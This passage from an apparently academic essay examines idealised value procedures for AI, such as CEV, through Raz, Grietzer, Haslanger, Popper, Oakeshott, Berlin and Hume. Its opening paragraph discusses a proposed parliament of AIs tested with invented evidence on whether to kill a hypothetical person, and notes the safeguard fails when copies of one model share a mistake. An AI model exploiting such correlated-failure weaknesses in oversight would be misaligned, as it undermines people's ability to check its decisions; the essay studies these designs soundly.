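They don't conclude that an AI should revise its values whenever it meets a good debunking argument. Revising too much could do irreversible harm, whereas people would have time to correct an AI that revises too little. They tentatively propose a parliament of AIs with different moral and metaethical outlooks, which may act only when its members largely agree. They suggest testing it with invented evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has an origin that undermines it. The members would then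 vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If the rules required consensus, one vote against would block the killing. But the safeguard fails if all the members make the same mistake, as copies of one model with different instructions may well do.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects more directly to using constructivism as a design, in which engineers would encode a rational procedure and let it produce the values. Spizzirri argues that engineers would still have to choose the procedure, and that data about human behaviour can't determine which one to choose. A person's choice of one answer over another may express a deep commitment, a passing whim, social conformity or a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same in each case. No collection of such records shows whether to use Korsgaard's procedure,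 T. M. Scanlon's test of whether anybody could reasonably reject a principle, or Jürgen Habermas's test of whether everyone affected could accept a norm in free discussion. Spizzirri adds that people reasoning in a world transformed by AI may reach different results from people reasoning in a world without it.

Spizzirri's point about data is correct, but constructivists never claimed that behaviour would pick out the right procedure. Korsgaard defends her procedure with an argument about what acting for a reason involves, and an engineer can assess that argument without any records of people's choices. The objection therefore counts most against a plan to have a machine learn the correct procedure by watching people. An engineer who chooses a procedure by argument has a different problem, because philosophers still disagree about steps such as the one from needing reasons to valuing humanity.

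Spizzirri's main target is a *closed* specification, which no longer changes in response to the activity it governs. CEV is less closed than most, because the extrapolated people may replace the method that produced them. But the first method still needs some standard for what counts as a mistake. If the programmers follow Korsgaard, the system will treat an ideally coherent Caligula's cruelty as an error and correct it before consulting him about anything, including which method to use next. If they follow Street, the system won't count his cruelty as an error, and he will still be cruel when he helps choose the next method.

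## How values depend on social practices

In a country that had never heard of duelling, nobody could challenge anyone to a duel. A man could shoot at someone who insulted him, but his neighbours would call it attempted murder. John Rawls explained this kind of dependence in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Some rules only sum up experience. People who have often had to decide whether to tell dying patients the truth may turn their decisions into a rule, but they could have made each decision without it. Other rules create the acts they govern. Anyone can throw a ball or run across a field, but nobody can steal a base without the game of baseball.

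Rawls thought that promises work the same way. He was defending utilitarianism, which judges by the good that results, against the charge that it lets people break promises too easily. He imagined a batter who knows that three strikes put him out but asks for a fourth because it would be best on the whole, which we would take as a joke. Someone who thinks she may break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good has failed to grasp what a promise is. She can argue for a different rule about promises, but then she is proposing to change the practice, which requires reasons of another kind. Rawls added that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life.

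This explains how a practice makes an act possible, but a value needs something more. The rules of a new board game would create hundreds of new moves, but they might not create anything worth caring about.

### How opera got its standards

In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) presents two theses about how values depend on social practices. The *special* thesis is that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices sustaining them. The *general* thesis is that, with some exceptions, all values depend on practices, either directly in this way or through other values that do.

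Opera is one of Raz's main examples. To know what an opera is, you need some idea of what makes one good, including that the words and the music should add meaning to each other. So the people who developed the form also created its standard of excellence. Raz finds it odd to suppose that Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered a kind of excellence that had always existed unnoticed.

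Raz also argues that nobody writes a good opera or becomes a good friend by accident. People have to know something about the kind of value involved and aim at it. They can't put much of this knowledge into words, so they have to pass it on through a shared practice. Without the practice there could never be a good opera, and Raz holds that a value exists only if something could have it.

A realist will resist the last step and can say that the excellence of opera was always there, and that the practice only gave people access to it. Raz accepts this account of natural beauty. He thinks people need concepts from their culture to appreciate a mountain, but the mountain would be beautiful without them. He rejects the account for opera because we ordinarily think of art forms and their excellences as beginning at some point in time, though he admits that speaking of values as existing at all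 is somewhat awkward. The two accounts differ about an idealised person living in 1400, about two centuries before the first operas. On the realist's account, she might have imagined opera well enough to see its excellence, whereas on Raz's account that excellence did not yet exist, though she might have imagined people creating it.

The link between a practice and its value can be loose. For Raz, a practice sustains a value if people act roughly as they would if they were aware of that value, and do so because they openly believe that acting this way is worthwhile, though they may be mistaken about why. For example, the Florentines who staged the first operas sustained the value of opera even though they wrongly thought they were reviving the way the ancient Greeks performed tragedy.

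Raz exempts four kinds of value from the special thesis: pure pleasures of sensation, beauty like that of a sunset, freedom and many other values that make it possible to pursue further goods, and the value of people themselves. Freedom is exempt because people can be free without anyone realising it, but it would have little point if there were nothing worth doing with it. Raz concludes that the values people can build a life around all depend on practices, directly or indirectly. People can find meaning in being a teacher or a doctor, but not in being a non-murderer. An idealising operation that ignored practices could therefore still yield advice to avoid pain and protect freedom, but little else.

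### Why Raz is not a relativist

According to Raz, a society can be wrong about its own values even if its practices created them. Once a value exists, it bears on everything, and people elsewhere can recognise it long after the practice has ended. The festivals for which Greek poets wrote tragedies disappeared many centuries ago, but the plays are still good, and readers who grew up with nothing of the kind can learn to see why.

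On Raz's view, a sustaining practice is necessary for certain values but never sufficient, and practices create bad things as well as good ones. The customs that make close friendship possible, for example, also make betrayal possible. To find out whether duelling really sustained a form of honour, we would have to use all the information and arguments we have, and the duellists' opinion of themselves would not settle the question.

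A practice is also usually not the *reason* why something is good. Raz points out that flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because other people think they do, so their suitability is a matter of convention. But although people learn from their culture to find lilies beautiful, nobody thinks lilies are beautiful because other people like them. Similarly, a critic defends the excellence of opera by pointing to what it does with music, words and acting, rather than to the fact that it has an audience.

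Practices can still have conflicting standards. Features that make a Byzantine church good would spoil a Gothic one, and a trial system built on a contest between two sides needs features that would be faults in one led by an official investigator. Raz answers that we first identify what kind of thing we are looking at, then judge it by the standards of that kind. A good Gothic church is a good building without qualification, even though the grounds for saying so come from Gothic architecture. Both churches can therefore be good without contradiction. But there may be no answer to which is better, so an idealised value procedure used to choose between two ways of life may establish only that each is good of its kind.

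Raz published the lectures as a book in 2003, with replies by three philosophers. In *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, Korsgaard (2003) examines Kant's argument that the fundamental characteristic of humanity is the power to set ends, and concludes that humanity is the ultimate source of value. Raz already exempts the value of people from his special thesis, so the disagreement is mostly about the direction of the dependence. Korsgaard holds that opera matters because beings who set ends have made it one of theirs, while Raz thinks the point of being able to value things is that there are things worth valuing, many of which practices have to supply. Korsgaard's answer would help an idealiser who wanted a starting point that people share whatever practices they grew up in. But the bare power to set ends does not indicate which ends to set, and some ends, such as singing Mozart well, are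 available only where the relevant practice exists.

The other two replies concern the dependence of values on social practices. Robert Pippin examines it in *The Conditions of Value*, and Bernard Williams discusses its implications for relativism and for the existence of values. On Williams's earlier account of reasons, even if opera is good, it gives a person a reason to listen only if she could come to care about it, given what she already cares about. Raz (2007) replied to all three and returned to the relation between social dependence and relativism, among other themes.

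### Tao on good mathematics

When practices change, their standards change too. Raz describes how a variant that people happen to like can become the new norm, and how one of several equally good interpretations of a value can become generally accepted. Neither change has to be an improvement. Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) gives a fuller account of how a practice might improve by its own standards, and discusses what the mathematician Terence Tao has written about good mathematics.

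Tao lists many qualities that a piece of mathematics can have, such as elegance, rigour and strength. He thinks the best work is also part of a larger story, because it builds on earlier achievements and leads to later ones. He has noticed that work with one of these qualities tends to produce more work with the others, and he tentatively conjectures that a single notion of quality underlies them all.

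Grietzer thinks Tao treats the way good results lead to one another as evidence that they share a quality worth caring about in its own right. On this view, it would misread Tao to split his account into a list of things worth having, such as elegant proofs and clear explanations, and a theory about how to get more of them. Belonging to a larger story would then be valuable only as a means. Grietzer compares the shared quality to health. A healthy tiger's body tends to keep itself healthy, and a body that didn't would hardly count as healthy. This tendency is part of what health is, but it doesn't define a tiger's health, since a healthy human's body has it too and we can tell the two apart.

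Grietzer turns the comparison into a condition. The words "mathematical excellence" refer to something only if there is a quality such that the mathematical actions with the most of it are also roughly the best at bringing about more of it. He says "roughly" to allow for exceptions. Suppose a billionaire promises research mathematics $100 billion if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would do more for the future of mathematics than almost any theorem, but it would not be good mathematics.

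Whether real practices meet this condition is an empirical question, and the essay's evidence is mainly Tao's impression of his own field. Some exceptions are ordinary and others are strange. For example, a beautiful proof can settle a question so completely that nobody has reason to return to it, yet mathematicians don't admire it less. Grietzer can allow this because he claims only that excellence usually leads to more excellence.

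Grietzer also claims, more importantly for idealisation, that a practice's ultimate standards are *partly defined* by the series of standards that people arrive at as they try to do excellent work. Mathematicians submit their best attempts, others build on some of them and ignore the rest, and their sense of what counts as good changes in the process. Grietzer calls this a selection process in a very broad sense, since the practitioners' own ideals guide it throughout. Someone who wants to steer mathematics in a particular direction has to do mathematics that is good enough for others to take up. If people promoted their favourite theories by every means available, the process would stop working. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's work on fraud to support the point that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably turn to faking and propaganda.

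### A universe full of Athenians

Suppose someone believes that Aristotle's philosophy is the best there has ever been, and can fill the universe with isolated planets where people reproduce classical Greek philosophy. Grietzer asks whether that person should do so. The question looks like an arithmetic problem, so one can try to calculate the answer.

Suppose Greek philosophy up to Aristotle is worth 100 points, and one continuous tradition that runs for thousands of years after him is worth 5,000. If points add up, a thousand copies of the Greek period are worth 100,000, twenty times as much as the long tradition. If a repeated idea counts only once, the thousand copies are worth 100 in total, and the long tradition is worth fifty times as much. And if early philosophers were great mainly because of what they made possible, copies that stop with Aristotle are worth very little. Grietzer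 mentions adjustments like these and says they try to answer bad questions, which have only arbitrary answers.

Philosophers have never needed to total philosophical value across separate histories. When a philosopher says that Aristotle surpassed his contemporaries, she is comparing contributions to a single conversation, using standards that come from that conversation. She can also ask whether finishing her book would do more for the subject than teaching another course. These comparisons concern different ways one history could continue. They don't determine how much one history is worth relative to a thousand others that never come into contact with it. Grietzer says the same about "aggregate democracy" and "overall mathematical excellence", and calls such things practice-internal quantities.

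The claim is easier to accept for totals than for every judgement made from outside. A universe with some philosophy in it seems better than an otherwise similar one with none, and you don't have to be doing philosophy to think so. Disagreement about the right formula doesn't prove that a question is senseless, because people also disagree about formulas for comparing the well-being of separate populations. But the badness of pain on one planet doesn't depend on pain on another, so there is at least something to count. A philosophical idea is original, deep or decisive partly because of what others have said, and a thousand Aristotles who have never heard of one another can't contribute to each other's subject.

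This means that *V*, the rule that derives values from improved people, would leave something out even if those people agreed completely. Suppose every extrapolated person cares deeply about philosophy. An AI that recorded this as "maximise philosophical excellence" would have to pick one of the formulas without any guidance from the people whose wishes it was carrying out. Most of them probably want to do philosophy themselves, or want others to be able to carry it on. Grietzer builds a decision rule for AI agents around wishes of this kind. In the case of CEV, that decision rule would give the AI a reason to leave room for philosophers and not to manufacture philosophy on their behalf.

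### Running a practice or predicting it

Idealised people might get beyond the practices they already have, because the idealising operation *I* could include practices. CEV asks what people would want if they had grown up farther together. If an AI simulated this in enough detail, the simulated people could found orchestras, argue about them and invent new art forms. Their standards would come from attempts at excellence, just as ours do. Grietzer partly concedes this. He recommends contributing to a practice over trying to steer it by forecast, but he allows that this may not deter an optimiser that could simulate whole civilisations.

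Whether an idealised value procedure must go through the history of a practice or could skip to the result depends partly on what the result is. In a note, Grietzer separates the activities within a practice from the judgements people make about them. He regards attempts at excellence as the best way to develop both, mainly for causal reasons in the case of the activities and mainly by definition in the case of the judgements. Causal processes often allow shortcuts. A computer can prove a theorem without repeating the two centuries of work that would have led mathematicians to it, and the theorem will be just as true. But whether the theorem is important depends on which questions mathematicians have come to care about, so a procedure can't simply skip that history when judging importance.

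But a result can be predictable even if it consists in a history. People's votes make someone the winner of an election, and pollsters often know the winner beforehand. In the same way, an AI might predict the musical standards of the year 2200 even though nobody, real or simulated, had played any of the music.

Raz's account of disagreement suggests that such forecasts would often be vague. People who know a great deal about novels can disagree about what makes a novel good, and sometimes neither side has overlooked a fact or made a mistake. The existing practice supports both views equally well, and Raz thinks that both can then be right. Later, one view may become the accepted standard. However well a forecaster understood the novel of 1840, she could not have predicted which view that would be without knowing about publishers, fashions and which writers would die young. Yudkowsky's term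 for this kind of uncertainty is "spread". An honest AI would report several possible standards with a probability for each, but would have no grounds for calling the most likely one the best.

A prediction also doesn't have the effects of the event it predicts. A candidate who leads in the polls hasn't taken office. Raz's special thesis requires a practice that exists or has existed, so a practice that exists only in a forecast can't sustain a value. If an AI in 1400 had predicted opera, it would have found out that people were capable of creating something valuable, not that operatic excellence was already valuable. People could have used the suggestion, but they would still have had to create opera themselves. Raz thinks that new goods take shape only through many repeated actions and dealings between people, and that they usually turn out rather different from what the innovators had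 in mind.

Suppose instead that the AI simulates the full history, with people who really believe their music is worth playing. This seems to meet Raz's condition, since a practice has existed and has sustained a value. The simulation could run two centuries in an afternoon, but it would have to include the rehearsals and arguments. The resulting standards, however, would belong to the simulated musicians. We would be like modern readers of Greek tragedy, who can learn to appreciate an excellence that other people created. The procedure was meant to find out what the existing community wants, but it would have created a new community with its own values.

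### When the practice is unjust

A faithful simulation of a practice would also carry its injustices forward. Every celebrated duel gave other young men a reason to fight, so duelling met much of Grietzer's condition for an excellence that reproduces itself. Grietzer admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread this way too. Raz answers that a practice is never enough to make something valuable and that we have to argue about each case. But the people arguing learned their concepts from the same society as the duellists.

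In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2021) holds that values can be objective and still depend on a particular history. Nobody could appreciate rock and roll before there were electric guitars, and there is no single best way to organise meals that every society should copy. People coordinate through shared meanings, as when everyone can tell from the desk and blackboard which end of a classroom is the front. Haslanger calls a set of such meanings an ideology when it organises people unjustly or keeps them from seeing what is valuable. People who have absorbed an ideology follow it without being forced.

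Adam Smith remarked that in England the poorest respectable person of either sex would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes, while in Scotland this was true only of men. A Scottish woman of the time, asked what she needed for a decent life, might sincerely have left out shoes. An idealiser would want to correct her answer if it came from a custom that ranked women below men. But she knew what shoes were and what it was like to go without them, so it isn't obvious what further fact would have changed her mind.

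Critics of such practices face a dilemma. If they bring in values from outside, they risk paternalism or, as the philosopher Axel Honneth warns, even despotism. If they use only the values that people in the practice already hold, those values may not be enough to break the ideology's hold. Many philosophers in the Frankfurt School tradition of social theory therefore favour *immanent* criticism. Haslanger describes one version in which the critic shows that an ideology is defective as a way of understanding the world, for example because it contradicts itself, and takes no moral stand of her own. Robin Celikates argues that ideologies stop people from questioning their own practices, so the critic should remove the obstacles and let people work out their values for themselves.

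Haslanger has some sympathy with this but thinks that critics can also reach moral conclusions. Critics have good reasons to want more than internal consistency. A contradiction shows that something has to change, but not what. A society that declares all men equal and keeps slaves could become consistent by freeing the slaves or by withdrawing the declaration. Other unjust practices may contain no contradiction. If Igor's neighbours ask why the better shot should be the more honourable man, someone may tell them that God guides the bullet, and given their beliefs, that is a good answer. Defenders of immanent criticism can reply that practices have aims as well as rules, and that slavery conflicts with the aims behind the declaration. This is often true, but people can disagree about which aims are the real ones, and someone who picks the better aims relies on a judgement about what is better.

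Haslanger's own account of how participants become critics centres on *consciousness raising*, in which people compare their experiences in a group and come to see their situation differently. It typically begins when someone refuses to go along with a practice or longs for an alternative. At this stage, the complaint may be no more than a whine. To find out whether the treatment is systematic or particular to them, the person tests their reaction on others in the same social position, preferably where members of the dominant group can't correct them. The group may need new words for what it finds. For example, members of the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974, discovered that people had considered all of them ugly because they were clever, and called this being "smart-ugly". Next, the group forms a hypothesis about what causes the pattern and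 checks it against the best available evidence. Its members make a moral claim on everyone else only after this check, and everyone else must weigh that claim against others.

In one of Haslanger's examples, boys at a high school in Maryland had circulated a list that scored girls' looks to two decimal places, from 5.5 to 9.4. The school gave one boy detention and considered the matter closed. Some of the girls knew about the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment and thought this was inadequate, and forty of them protested at the main office the next day. At a two-and-a-half-hour meeting, girls described the harassment and abuse they had suffered in and out of school. The boy responsible said afterwards that where talking about girls' looks is normal, making a list hadn't seemed so terrible. He already knew about the list, but he had learned how it fitted into the rest of the girls' lives.

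The girls reached their conclusion by applying ideas from a movement to their school, so they did not need a standpoint outside all human practices. Haslanger points out that everyone moves between several social worlds, such as home, work and religion, and that what people learn in one can make them question another. Criticism of a particular practice can therefore come from elsewhere in human life. This removes much of the dilemma, which rested on the assumption that a critic must be either limited to the practice's own ideas or unfamiliar with the practice.

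However, shared grievances, a new vocabulary and a sudden sense of clarity also produce neo-Nazis. Haslanger replies that neo-Nazis' claims rest on hypotheses that the evidence refutes. She concedes that evidence won't refute every misguided claim, that some disagreements may be entirely moral, and that she has yet to give full criteria for objectivity. She also relies on moral truths that she thinks we know without any theory, such as that the Atlantic slave trade was wrong. That example is hard to dispute, but relying on such truths means that her method extends moral knowledge people already have. A group that began without any such knowledge could follow every step and still reach the wrong conclusions.

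In an idealised value procedure, people who "knew more" would drop refuted hypotheses quickly, which real groups often fail to do. More knowledge is less certain to produce the change in outlook that comes first. The boys already had the facts about the list but still needed to hear from the girls, who in turn needed to talk to one another. CEV's condition that people grow up farther together could cover this if the AI models small groups who talk among themselves. If it models a single conversation in which the most confident people keep correcting everyone else, the complaint may never form.

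Haslanger distinguishes whether a complaint is justified from whether it persuades everybody, and she notes that even members of the group on whose behalf it is made may not all support it. If a minority could still see that a practice was unjust when the majority, even after reflection, could not, CEV's requirement of strong agreement might let the minority stop the AI from entrenching the practice, but it would not let them get the practice changed.

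## Anti-Utopian arguments and values beyond the conditions of existing practices

People usually know what is wrong with a practice before they know what should replace it. The schoolgirls in Haslanger's example could demand an end to harassment without describing an ideal school. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels likewise wrote at length about the failings of capitalism but refused to describe in detail the socialism they hoped would follow. Other anti-Utopian writers have also argued that nobody can specify or justify an ideal way of life from outside the practices people live by, or before those practices exist. CEV names no ideal society, so some of these arguments may not apply to it. Others count against any attempt to settle now what people would value under very different conditions.

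### Knowing the ideal in advance

The socialists whom Marx and Engels called utopian planned their ideal societies in great detail. Charles Fourier gave hour-by-hour work schedules for members of his future communities, and Robert Owen specified cooling-off periods for divorce. Engels thought socialists could say that the opposition between town and country would have to disappear, but that they became utopian once they prescribed how. In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, the political theorist Leopold reconstructs three arguments for refusing to draw up such plans and rejects them all.

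One anti-utopian argument is that detailed plans for a future society are undemocratic, and to that extent undesirable, because they limit people's self-determination. Engels expected a later generation to settle relations between the sexes for itself, without caring what anyone in his own day thought it should do. Leopold denies that a plan limits anyone's self-determination, because it doesn't brainwash people or take away their options. A tourist can ignore a guidebook's advice to go up the Eiffel Tower, and the book may help her decide where she does want to go.

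This reply works because nobody has to follow the guidebook, whereas in CEV a machine carries out the results. If an AI acted now on its prediction of what Engels's later generation would decide about marriage, that generation would grow up with the matter already settled. Leopold accepts that people can object on democratic grounds to how a plan is carried out, and this is such an objection. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where nobody can predict what humanity will decide, but a better predictor would find fewer such cases. People's freedom to decide would then depend on whether their extrapolated selves wanted them to have it, as most of them probably would.

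Another argument is that useful plans are impossible. In 1881, Marx wrote to the Dutch socialist Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis about a proposal that a forthcoming congress discuss which laws socialists should pass on taking power. Marx thought the question had no answer, because everything would depend on the circumstances at the time. He claimed that before 1789 nobody in France had the least idea how the middle class's demands would be carried out. As Leopold sets out the reasoning, a plan is useful only if it helps people build the ideal society, and it can do that only if it is accurate. To be accurate, it must predict all the circumstances that will shape that society, which nobody can do.

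Leopold agrees that nobody can plan an ideal society accurately, but he doesn't think a plan has to be accurate to be useful. Someone who plans where she wants to be in fifteen years won't foresee a job offer or a death in the family, but planning still gives her some control over her life. Besides serving as plans, descriptions of an ideal society can be used to criticise the present or to make an abstract goal vivid enough to work for.

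Karl Popper gave a stricter argument from ignorance in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will only discover later, since anyone who could state the discovery now would already have made it. So nobody can predict the future course of history. CEV's designers can accept this, because they leave the prediction to an AI that might already know what people would otherwise take centuries to find out. But Popper added that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If he is right, an AI might foresee what people would learn without it, but not how its own later discoveries would change their lives.

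Popper also made a practical argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). The utopian engineer chooses an ideal and rebuilds all of society to fit it. When so much changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Rebuilding on this scale also takes concentrated power, and people with that much power tend to suppress complaints that could show them their mistakes. Popper preferred *piecemeal* reform, which tackles the worst present evils one at a time. People find it easier to agree that unemployment is bad than to agree on an ideal society, and a failed insurance scheme does limited damage. Popper objects to changes that are large and hard to undo, so his argument applies to CEV if the AI acts on its results everywhere at once, even though CEV does not specify the ideal. The argument has little force against a procedure that people use only for advice.

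Marx and Engels also thought that plans were *unnecessary*. On their theory of history, the basic structure of socialism grows inside capitalism without anyone designing it, and people only have to release it. Marx compared the working class to a midwife, and he thought producers' cooperatives were early signs of the new society. Leopold objects that Marx and Engels never identify what would design socialism in the way that nature designs a baby. He thinks later history makes their confidence look even less justified.

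CEV resembles the midwife's work in that the AI has to bring out wishes that people in some sense already have, so nobody needs to design a good future. One can then ask, as Leopold asks of Marx, what would ensure that these wishes add up to anything satisfactory. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that anything would, so he wants the AI to shut down or call for help if they don't.

### Why critics may still need an ideal

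Living in an unjust society might also affect people's ability to think about a just one. Stahl's *Beyond the nonideal* examines several such arguments from critical theory, the tradition that includes the Frankfurt School. Some hold that social structures can mislead people about how those structures work. Theodor Adorno made a similar point about imagination, arguing that even the sharpest critic would be a different person in a free society and so can't rely on what attracts him now.

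Stahl replies that if injustice distorts people's judgement about the ideal, it should distort their judgement about small improvements too. Arguments from this distortion therefore give no special reason to prefer Popper's piecemeal approach. They also depend on the assumption that oppressed people can't resist the distortion, although many movements have begun with people who imagined a life without their particular oppression.

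He finds an argument about concepts more convincing, and traces it to Hegel and Marx. People's political concepts reflect the purposes of the practices in which they use them. An ideal society would have different practices, and its members would have learned things on the way there that we have not. They would therefore probably state their principles in concepts that we lack, and they might reject ours. A medieval peasant asked to describe a just society might have mentioned fair dues at harvest and lords who kept their obligations, but she would hardly have had the concept of a secret ballot.

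This argument applies to procedures as well as blueprints. If *V* uses our present vocabulary to describe what improved people want, the description may be wrong, but if it uses their vocabulary, we may not understand it.

Stahl nevertheless thinks that critics lose a lot if they give up ideals altogether. An ideal can show which small reforms lead in the right direction, stop people from mistaking a feature of their own society for a permanent limit, and help them tolerate temporary compromises. Without one, they may get used to asking for very little.

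Stahl explains how people can form such ideals from inside their own society. A practice contains a *social contradiction* if one of its norms directs people towards further standards that they become less able to meet the better they follow the norm. On Stahl's reading, Marx thought liberal capitalism was contradictory in this way. Its norms direct people to value individual freedom and to pursue it through contracts and voluntary exchange, but once everybody does so, the resulting economy leaves most people with little freedom. They can't solve this by applying their existing concepts more carefully, so they have reason to look for a form of life without the contradiction. They must also be able to understand, from within the new form of life, why the old one had seemed justified.

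Some writers would drop the ideal society and keep only an ideal process. Stahl discusses Böker's proposal for a "meta-utopia", in which people with many different ideals keep proposing and revising them. Like CEV in its role as a starting process, the meta-utopia describes how to arrive at answers and leaves the answers open. Stahl objects that the process might keep producing new ideals that are no better justified than the earlier ones. He would judge each ideal partly by how well it responds to a contradiction people really face.

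Stahl would also ask which ideals people would endorse if oppression had not distorted their deliberation. This is a modest idealised value procedure, since its results would guide people in one society at one time, and their successors could replace them. His version of the anti-Utopian argument therefore allows idealisation for guidance, but not for settling once and for all what justice is.

### Practical knowledge and written plans

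Michael Oakeshott, an English political philosopher, thought planners misunderstood the kind of knowledge people live by. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), he argued that every skilled activity involves two kinds of knowledge. People can write down *technical* knowledge as rules, but *practical* knowledge exists only in use, and they learn it by working alongside someone who has it. A plan contains only technical knowledge, so someone who relied on it alone would lack much of what she needed to know, just as a cookery book is little use to a person who has never been in a kitchen.

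In *Rational Conduct* (1950), Oakeshott discusses the Victorian designers who promoted bloomers as the rational dress for women cyclists. They believed they had considered only the human body and the bicycle, but shorts would have been better for cycling. Oakeshott concludes that they had been asking what would suit a bicycle and also be acceptable for an English girl to wear in 1880. Bloomers were a good answer to that question, and the designers were mistaken only in thinking they had set local custom aside.

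The designers of an idealised value procedure could make the same mistake. Someone who makes calm and consistency conditions of the procedure might believe she has worked out what rational reflection involves, when she has described the habits of people she considers reasonable. Oakeshott's argument therefore applies to idealising conditions as much as to institutions. It has less force against a system that learns from many examples of good and bad judgement, since apprentices learn in much the same way. But a teacher can correct an apprentice when an unfamiliar ingredient arrives, while nobody has practical knowledge of how to advise a being like galaxy Joe.

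Oakeshott proposed that reformers instead pursue what existing arrangements already hint at. He thought the only good argument for giving women the vote was that the law had already given them equal standing in most other important respects. This seems too restrictive. Englishwomen in 1800 had no such standing, so by his reasoning they had no good argument for the vote, even though they had more to complain about.

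### Goods that exclude one another

Isaiah Berlin doubted that an ideal society could exist even if people knew everything they needed to. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he describes an old belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that the true answers fit together like pieces of a jigsaw. Berlin rejects the last of these claims. He argues that there are many genuine goods and that some exclude others by their nature, however well people organise things, so a society that contained all of them in full is incoherent as well as unattainable. He credits Machiavelli with showing him that the humility of a good Christian doesn't combine with the ambition and public vigour of a good citizen of the Roman republic.

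Some of these conflicts would ease if people lived longer. Someone who lived a thousand years could spend a century in a monastery and another in the army. But a nun who enters a convent at twenty may want to give her *whole* life to God, and she couldn't do that and also be a general, however long she lived.

Berlin's argument works well against a blueprint that promises every good at once, but an idealised value procedure need not promise that. Improved people might recognise that goods conflict and ask for a world in which some can be nuns and others generals, and CEV would leave both alone unless there were strong agreement to interfere. The argument is a more serious problem for ambitious value learning, which has to rank every possible outcome on a single scale. If Berlin is right, that scale would settle many conflicts that the people themselves had no decisive reason to settle either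 way.

Leaving people free to choose also excludes some goods. For example, a community may value living where everyone shares one faith and nobody has considered any other, but it can't live that way in a world designed to keep alternatives available.

### When the conditions of a value disappear

Many values seem to depend on facts about human life that technology might change. In general form, the argument from these facts is:

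1. Some values have a point only under certain conditions, such as scarcity or mortality.
2. The future that a procedure has to guide, or the idealising operation itself, removes some of these conditions.
3. Once its conditions have gone, a value no longer has a point.
4. So people's present values, however much a procedure improves them, can't show what would be worth caring about there.

David Hume gives the classic example in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines that nature supplies everyone with as much of everything as they could want. If someone takes my coat, I can reach out for another just as good. People would have no use for a distinction between mine and yours, and justice, by which Hume mainly means respect for property, would never have occurred to them. He says the same of people so generous that each cares as much about everyone else's interests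 as about her own. In a shipwreck, though, survivors grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owns it. Rules of property are useful in conditions between these extremes.

In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, Sand (2024) mentions scarcity, mortality, limited altruism, limited information and reasonable disagreement as conditions that theorists of justice often treat as fixed. He defends technological utopias because they make readers ask whether these conditions are permanent and how our idea of justice would change without them. He doesn't want readers to treat these utopias as forecasts or policies, and he concedes that many are uninspiring.

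A utopia used in this way raises questions about principles without prescribing any. In *Skepticism about unconstrained utopianism*, Hall criticises a different approach, that of political theorists who think we must work out which principles would govern perfectly moral people before we can determine how to live. An idealised value procedure comes close to that approach if it applies the rules that improved people would make for one another to people as they are. It can avoid this by using the advice that improved people would give to people as they are.

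Printing offers a partial test of Hume's claim about abundance. Once a book exists, copying it is cheap, and someone who copies mine doesn't deprive me of it. Yet in 1710 the British Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, which gave authors the sole right to print their new books for fourteen years, and for another fourteen if they were still alive. Parliament extended the old practice of property to a new kind of thing because copies had become plentiful but writers' time had not. This fits Hume's view that property needs scarcity of some kind. It also suggests that abundance in one respect will often leave something else scarce. Even if houses were unlimited, for example, only one family could live in the house nearest the lake.

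Arguments about mortality are harder to test. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who took an elixir that has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years. She is now bored and cold, refuses to take it again, and dies. Williams thinks she had little alternative. He argues that we want to go on living because of *categorical* desires, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, which are not conditional on our being alive. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually have had every experience that could mean much to someone like her. If it changes completely, it is unclear why she should now want the life that follows.

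John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures, including music and friendship, can be repeated without end if they are spaced out. The objection about changing character also seems too strong. Most seventeen-year-olds are glad to expect another sixty years, although they know they will stop caring about much of what they care about now.

Samuel Scheffler makes a broader claim in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He doubts that beings who knew they could never die would have values much like ours. To value something is partly to give it priority, he argues, and people have to set priorities because their time is limited. They also think of a life as having stages and as exposed to illness, danger and loss. But time can be scarce even within an endless life. If Ana were immortal, she could still miss her daughter's concert tonight, and her daughter's childhood would still end. She would,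 however, lose the urgency that comes from having perhaps forty more years in which to do everything.

CEV's idealising conditions can weaken the urgency that comes from having a limited life, even if CEV makes nobody immortal. Someone who has a thousand years to decide what is worth doing in an eighty-year life may no longer understand what it is like to have only eighty years.

Premise 3, that a value has no point once its conditions have gone, covers several different outcomes. Before 1846, surgeons operated without effective anaesthetics, so patients needed great courage and admired speed in a surgeon. Robert Liston was famous for amputating a leg within a few minutes. Once ether arrived, patients no longer needed courage to lie still during surgery, so that use for courage *disappeared*. Surgical skill was *transformed*, because surgeons now had time for careful work that patients could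 not have borne before. The value of surviving the operation had never depended on how surgeons worked.

### Promising among people who can read intentions

Promising is a harder case. Imagine people who can read one another's present intentions without error but are otherwise like us. They get tired, change their minds, and depend on one another's help.

They would learn nothing about each other's intentions from promises. If I said I would help you and didn't mean it, you would see that at once, so nobody could make a lying promise. One form of trust would disappear too. You could no longer take my word for what I intend when you couldn't check, and I could no longer deserve credit for being honest when I could have deceived you.

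Promising would still have a point even if people could read each other's intentions, because an intention that you can read today may not last until tomorrow. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume describes two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on both days, but each doubts that the other would return the favour, so they work alone and both lose part of their harvest.

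Suppose your corn ripens first. If I help you today, I take the risk that you won't help me tomorrow. I can see that you sincerely intend to return the help, but by morning your corn is in and your back hurts, so you may no longer want to help me.

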